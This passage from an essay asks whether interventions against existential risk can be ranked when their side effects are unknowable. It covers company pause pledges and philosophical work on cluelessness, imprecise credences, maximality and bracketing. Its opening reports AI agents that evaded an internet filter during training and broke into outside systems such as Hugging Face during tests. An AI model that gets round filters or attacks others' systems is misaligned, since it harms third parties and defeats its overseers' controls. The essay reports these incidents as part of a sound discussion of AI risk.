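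In September OpenAI paused again, this time more broadly. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributes the pause to an agent that got round a filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. By the end of the month it had also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

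So companies do sometimes pause, even in a close race. But the 2023 statement recommended stopping when a company detects dangerous capabilities, ideally before they do any harm, whereas the summer pauses came after AI systems had broken into other organisations. The pauses were also short and mostly partial. OpenAI restarted its largest run less than a week before it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

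It is unclear what would have happened without any history of pledges. Years of discussion about when to stop may have made it easier for managers to do so. But any company might have halted work after its software attacked someone else, just as an airline grounds its planes after a crash. Anthropic paused some of its work without the old promise, which suggests that the promise wasn't necessary for a short pause. We can't tell from this whether the promise would have led to a longer one.

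The summer's breaches also complicate the most popular recommendation in the surveys. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and Anthropic's models got into real systems during similar tests. In 2023, nearly all the specialists had agreed that companies should run such tests. They may well have been right, because a company that never tested its models might have discovered these abilities only after releasing them to millions of people. But the safety of a test depends on how well the company isolates the model, and a survey about whether companies should run tests can't show that.

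### What cases chosen in hindsight can show

People remember OpenAI, human feedback and pause pledges because they became important or controversial, so these cases can't show how often specialists judge correctly. Suppose funders backed 100 projects to reduce existential risk, and 70 did. Critics and supporters could each still write a persuasive history by choosing five cases that fit their view.

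A coin-tosser would judge the direction of all three cases correctly one time in eight. Telling a specialist who is right 60% of the time from a coin-tosser would take about 150 independent cases, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the specialist is right 75% of the time, about 23 cases would be enough. But more cases would help only if their right answers were known, and for existential risk no case has an agreed answer, because even survival would be almost no evidence of which judgements were right.

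Hindsight is more useful for checking whether an intervention worked the way it was supposed to. OpenAI's board was meant to restrain the company, but it failed the first time it publicly tried. Anthropic's promise was meant to hold under competitive pressure, but the company withdrew it. These failures are a good reason to put less trust in similar plans that rely on a company to act against its commercial interest. They are a weaker reason to call the original decisions foolish, since the alternatives might have been worse.

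Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Someone who remembers Alexander's essay may forget the many warnings from the same period that came to nothing. To avoid this, a funder could write down, before making a grant, what should happen within two or three years if the plan is working, how likely that is, and how likely it would be without the grant. After a few dozen grants, these records would show whether the funder could predict the intermediate steps, though not how the grants affected existential risk. A funder who can't predict those steps has little reason to trust a ranking that depends on them.

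## Can interventions be ranked when their side effects cannot be foreseen?

A funder could correctly predict every intermediate step in a grant's plan and still raise existential risk, because most of the grant's effects fall outside the plan. For example, a researcher funded today will influence colleagues, products and laws for decades. Funders can allow for ordinary errors in their estimates if they know roughly how large those errors are. The deepest objection to ranking, known as cluelessness, is that nobody knows even roughly how wrong their estimates of side effects are, so nobody can judge an intervention's overall effect.

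### Side effects that cancel out in expectation

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) starts with someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a delay of seconds changes which child they conceive. Everything those children do depends partly on the decision to stop. Such effects don't fade with time, and they probably won't balance out exactly. Suppose the help is worth one unit of good and sets off 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be one unit of good or one of harm. The later effects will on average add up to about 80 units of net good or net harm, so nobody can know whether helping made the world better.

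Greaves thinks this "simple" cluelessness is harmless. For every story in which helping the lady leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her leads to one. The later effects therefore have an expected value of zero, and the choice can be judged by the immediate benefit of helping her.

Greaves's reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a 50% chance, while dividing them into ten colours gives it 10%. The philosopher James Lenman therefore rejects this kind of reasoning. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be sound, because everyone relies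 on one for coin tosses and medical trials, though she admits that nobody knows exactly how to state it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

In a "complex" case, we have specific reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better than another's, specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

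Many efforts to reduce AI risk fit this description. Research on AI control, meaning ways to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, could prevent a takeover. It could also make companies complacent, so that they deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. It is less plausible that refusing to fund the research would make companies complacent, so the possible harm does not cancel out, and anyone ranking the research has to weigh it against the benefit.

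Greaves also gives a reason not to take the problem too seriously. People face the same difficulty when they choose a job or decide whether to go to war, with good arguments on each side and no agreed way to weigh them, but most choose without concluding that they have no grounds for their choice. She leaves open whether cluelessness is a deep problem.

### When one set of probabilities is not enough

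Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, turns the worry into an argument about what we can rationally prefer. He compares the same mosquito nets with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. A wish cost about $7,500 on average, while the nets saved a young child's life for about $4,500. He argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good still needn't prefer the nets. The argument has four premises:

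1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between our options comes from their long-term effects.
2. Our evidence about those effects is too poor to justify precise probabilities, so a reasonable person has a whole set of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every relevant possibility. Philosophers call this having imprecise credences.
3. We should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. This is the maximality rule.
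4. The set is varied enough that some function in it favours Make-A-Wish.

The first premise is true almost by definition for any ranking by existential risk, since extinction and permanent loss are long-term effects. The second is at least as plausible for AI as for nets. Mogensen says we lack good evidence that efforts to spread awareness of the dangers of AI and synthetic biology work, and are unlikely to get any. The third premise is about rationality in general, so if it is true, it applies to AI projects too.

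The fourth premise is harder to apply to safety research. Nets affect extinction risk only by accident, through population, growth and the environment, whereas safety research is meant to reduce it. That is a reason to expect more agreement among probability functions about its effect, though it doesn't guarantee agreement. Mogensen is only "antecedently sceptical" that efforts aimed at the far future would pass his test, and he leaves the detailed comparison to later work. Even for the nets, he admits that he can't prove the fourth premise and relies on intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of causes, but he lacks a theory of rational choice that supports them without understating how little we know.

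### Conclusions that keep reversing

Long before this exchange, Bostrom had noticed that people who think carefully about the far future often reverse their own conclusions. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compares the experience to hiking with a compass and then discovering that the needle has come loose. He uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that each reverse the previous conclusion.

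His main example is funding for nanotechnology:

- It could improve medicine and energy, so we should fund it.
- It could also produce terrible weapons, so we shouldn't.
- Irresponsible people will develop it if responsible people don't, so we should.
- The responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so we shouldn't.
- Serious preparation will start only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, so we should start at once.
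- Superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, so it should come first and we should oppose the funding.
- Opposition would alienate the scientists whose cooperation we need, so we should work with them instead.

Bostrom sees no reason to think the reversals stop there. He suggests we meet fewer of them in ordinary life because billions of people have already tried to live well and learned from the results. In the same talk, he guessed that slower progress in computer hardware and AI would be better, and so would faster progress on controlling AI, but he found the effect of economic growth very hard to judge. He doubted whether a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for a computer science department improves the world, since the main effect might be to speed up AI.

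Two claims support his worry: people have repeatedly found considerations that reverse earlier conclusions, and nothing suggests that they have found the last one. Both are plausible for AI, where the effects of growth, publication and training from human feedback all became less clear as people examined them. Even if both claims are true, our current conclusion can still be more likely right than wrong. Suppose that after every reversal, including the latest, there is the same chance q of at least one more. The current conclusion is right if the number of remaining reversals is even, which has probability 1 ÷ (1 + q). This is 67% if q is 50%, and 53% if q is 90%.

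This reassurance depends on people searching equally hard whatever they have concluded so far. If they stop searching when they like the answer, welcome conclusions will more often have a reversal that nobody has found. If another reversal remains to be found after 90% of welcome conclusions but only 20% of unwelcome ones, a welcome conclusion is right only 12% of the time. A funder who knew the actual percentages could correct for them, but nobody knows them.

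### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni makes the most sweeping argument from this kind of ignorance. His argument concerns unawareness, meaning that we have never thought of many of the possible consequences and understand others only as vague categories such as "misaligned AI takes over". Mogensen's argument concerns possibilities that we can describe but can't assign precise probabilities to. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* argues that Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out crucial considerations that nobody has discovered.

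*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues from three premises. The normative premise is that preferring A to B for the good of all requires some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find A better. The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason to favour either action, and no reason to call them equal. The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for any two actions. If all three are true, impartial concern for others never gives us grounds to prefer one action to another, though other values, such as honesty and compassion, still can.

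An earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), applies the argument to someone considering work on AI control. The research could speed up AI development, make companies complacent or draw in people who would have reduced risk more by doing something else. DiGiovanni guesses that the work could do anything from lowering the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1 point. He says that he made these figures up, and that this is his point, because nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

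He distinguishes two ways an intervention can fail. First, we may be wrong about whether the outcome we aim for is better, for instance because we can't compare a universe that humans settle with one that misaligned AI settles. Second, the intervention may not bring about that outcome, or may do other damage on the way, such as provoking a war between great powers. Ranking interventions by existential risk mostly avoids the first problem, because a permanent loss of humanity's potential counts as a catastrophe whatever an AI then does with the universe, but it doesn't avoid the second at all. The empirical premise is therefore weaker for existential risk than for total value, though it still applies.

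In the old lady's case, the effects nobody has thought of cancel out. DiGiovanni argues that they need not cancel out here, because new discoveries break the symmetry. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of AI systems and then realise that public sympathy could help a misaligned AI take over. This should probably change what you expect of the effects you still haven't thought of, but it is unclear by how much. People who like to act may notice more benefits and cautious people more harms, and everyone hears the ideas that interest their friends. A commenter answered that if new discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni responded that the evidence suggests several different corrections, with no clear way to combine them.

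The empirical premise is the easiest to doubt. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, objects that nobody can say where understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni proposes that we suspend judgement once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That test is reasonable, but we have to apply it to one pair of actions at a time, and some pairs should pass. He also quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable probability function makes work on AI risk nearly worthless. He fairly replies that they underestimate the potential for harm, but his invented range doesn't show how likely that harm is.

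### An order without a sign

The maximality rule can rank one intervention above another even if nobody knows whether either of them lowers risk. The invented case below has two admissible probability functions, meaning functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. The figures are changes, in percentage points, in humanity's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

| | First function | Second function |
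|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Intervention B | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A's advantage over B | +0.1 | +0.2 |

A is better than B on both functions, so someone who has to fund one of them should fund A. But both are worse than doing nothing on the first function and better on the second, so we can't compare either with doing nothing. If the funder could also keep the money, these figures give no reason to choose funding A over keeping it, or the reverse, but they do give a reason not to fund B, since A is better.

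Changing one number is enough to remove the ranking. If B's effect on the first function is −0.1 instead of −0.3, B is better than A by 0.1 points on that function, but A is better by 0.2 points on the other. We then can't rank any two of the three options.

Two real interventions can still be ranked if their unknown side effects are the same. For example, if two teams would do the same control research, the one that is more careful not to publish results that speed up AI ranks higher.

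However, we can't rank a larger grant to the same team against a smaller one if the effects grow with the budget. Doubling B's budget would then change its effects to −0.6 and +0.2, which is more harm on the first function and more good on the second. So when we don't know whether work helps or harms, it is easier to say who should do it than how much should be done.

DiGiovanni agrees that under this rule, asking whether an intervention is positive may be the wrong question. But he thinks that at present we are probably clueless about how any pair of interventions compares. Even careful publication could have hidden downsides, such as keeping useful results from other safety researchers. The example shows that not knowing the sign of an intervention's effect doesn't by itself rule out ranking it, but someone still has to argue that, for each real pair, the difference between the two is easier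 to judge than either effect.

### Acting on a single best guess

Greaves mentions the sceptical response that each of us should settle on one probability function and choose the option with the highest expected value. This would remove the whole problem. In the example, it means deciding how much weight to put on the first function.

| Weight on the first function | A | B | B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
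| 20% | +0.20 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| 50% | +0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.04 |

Any weight gives a complete ranking and determines whether each intervention raises or lowers risk. A beats the original B at every weight because it wins on both functions. A beats the changed B only if the weight is below two-thirds, and A lowers risk only if the weight is below 60%.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) defends using best guesses. He treats the uncertainty as a sign that our probabilities are fragile, meaning that more evidence or thought could easily shift them. He argues that people who commit to specific probabilities make better decisions than people who leave them vague. He also notes that forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, and infers that similar thinking should beat chance at identifying which actions are better.

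The main objection is that choosing 50% over 70% is arbitrary when the evidence favours neither. Having to act doesn't supply a reason for either number, since people can also act without one. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that indeterminate beliefs can be rational, but that accepting this doesn't by itself imply large changes in which causes to support.

Lewis's appeal to forecasting is a stronger defence, but a limited one. Geopolitical forecasters learn from questions that resolve within months or years and involve fairly familiar causes. Their record supports best guesses about whether a law will pass or a company will adopt a safeguard. It is much weaker evidence about how the safeguard will affect the chance of catastrophe decades later, where nobody gets feedback. Best guesses always restore a full ranking, but we have good reason to think it beats chance only to the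 extent that it depends on the more familiar steps.

### Doing well across many models

A more cautious approach is to choose whatever does well on many probability functions, as Bostrom's robustness test recommends. The maximality rule is a strict version of this, because a single function that ranks the options differently can prevent a preference. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that there is no sharp line between admissible and inadmissible functions. If A does better on 99 reasonable functions and B does better on one far-fetched one, it seems wrong for the ranking to depend on whether we admit the last one. Mogensen himself allows in a footnote that functions might belong to the admissible set in degrees.

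Ignoring outliers would let us rank many pairs of interventions again, including some that maximality leaves unranked. But what counts as an outlier depends on how we count the probability functions. Someone could split the far-fetched function into fifty slightly different versions and so turn it from an outlier into a third of the total. The chance that a book is red similarly depends on how finely we divide the colours. Giving each function a weight avoids this problem, but if we then average the functions, we return to a single best guess.

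Mogensen discusses another rule, maxmin, which ranks options by their lowest expected value on any function. It always gives a complete ranking, but the result depends on how likely survival is to begin with. If that chance is 90% on the first function and 60% on the second, every option does worst on the second, where survival is 60.3% with A, 60.1% with B and 60% with neither. A then comes first and doing nothing last. If the starting chances are swapped, doing nothing comes first. In effect, only the most pessimistic function determines the ranking, and Mogensen finds it hard to believe that rationality *requires* such pessimism.

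A combination of interventions can be a robust choice even when none of them is robust alone. Mogensen recounts a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga about two bets on an event whose probability is very unclear. One pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the other does the reverse. The maximality rule allows someone to refuse each bet in turn, even though taking both guarantees $5. Mogensen counts this against the rule, but it also suggests that funders could combine projects whose possible harms offset each other. Suppose project C changes survival by −0.2 points on the first function and +0.3 on the second, while project D does the reverse. We can't rank either project against doing nothing, but together they add 0.1 points on both functions.

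A funder might pair a grant for control research in this way with a grant for outside inspectors who watch for complacency. The package ranks above doing nothing only if the effects add together and the two projects go wrong in opposite circumstances. It does not protect against a danger that neither function includes, which is DiGiovanni's main worry.

### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, proposes that we bracket, or set aside, the consequences of an action that we are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. For example, we may have no idea how mosquito nets will affect the next million years, but we know that they prevent children from dying of malaria now, so we have a reason to donate.

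This fits common sense, and Clifton's theory is an attempt to specify exactly which consequences to bracket by considering separate "locations of value", which might be people or regions of space and time. The result can depend on which locations are used. If they are people, the nets clearly benefit a child who would have died. If one location is the child's village over the next two hundred years, it also includes everyone later born there, and we may be clueless about the total effect. Clifton isn't fully convinced by the theory, which has other problems, including rankings that may be circular and an incomplete account of choices made in sequence.

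A more basic difficulty is that people most often feel clueless about effects on existential risk, so bracketing usually removes what a ranking by risk is meant to compare. It leaves a ranking by nearer and clearer benefits, which tends to favour work such as preventing malaria. Someone might answer that advanced AI could soon kill the children protected by malaria nets, so AI safety has near-term benefits too. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness* replied that we would still need a concrete intervention that lowers AI risk in expectation, and doubted that we know of one. The commenter also stressed that bracketing is a separate theory of what doing better means. It doesn't guarantee a higher expected value, so it can't justify an existing ranking by existential risk.

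### Learning more before acting

Bostrom recommends more strategic analysis and capacity building, and advises against hasty, irreversible acts. He also recommends changing our plans less than a surprising new argument seems to justify, since another argument may soon support the opposite change.

In the two-function example, if free and reliable research showed which function was right before anyone had to act, we could do nothing under the first function and choose A under the second, with results of 0 and +0.3. Doing the research first would never be worse than A or doing nothing, and would sometimes be better than each. It would therefore rank above both, even though A and doing nothing would remain incomparable with each other.

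Delay usually does some harm, and even a little can remove this advantage. If waiting lowers each result by 0.02 points, the results become −0.02 and +0.28. Learning first still does better than B on both functions, but it now does worse than doing nothing on the first and worse than A on the second. Strict maximality then gives no reason to prefer it to either, even though waiting could avoid a loss ten times as large as the one it causes. Most people would probably still choose to learn first, which seems to me a reason not to let a tiny loss on one function block a preference.

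Waiting can also do harm in ways that are hard to foresee. In a discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a commenter warns that a group that accumulates resources indefinitely may attract others who have military and political power and want to take those resources. DiGiovanni adds that leaving a problem to our successors has the same kinds of unknown effects as acting now. Someone who saves money might miss the only moment when a project would have worked, and research on AI risk may speed up AI.

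Research therefore helps more with some questions than with others. Researchers can check within a few years whether companies that adopt control measures become less careful, but they cannot list possibilities that nobody has yet imagined. An answer about the companies would narrow the range of reasonable estimates for every project on control measures. Researchers could then drop the first or second function in the example without waiting to see whether humanity survives.
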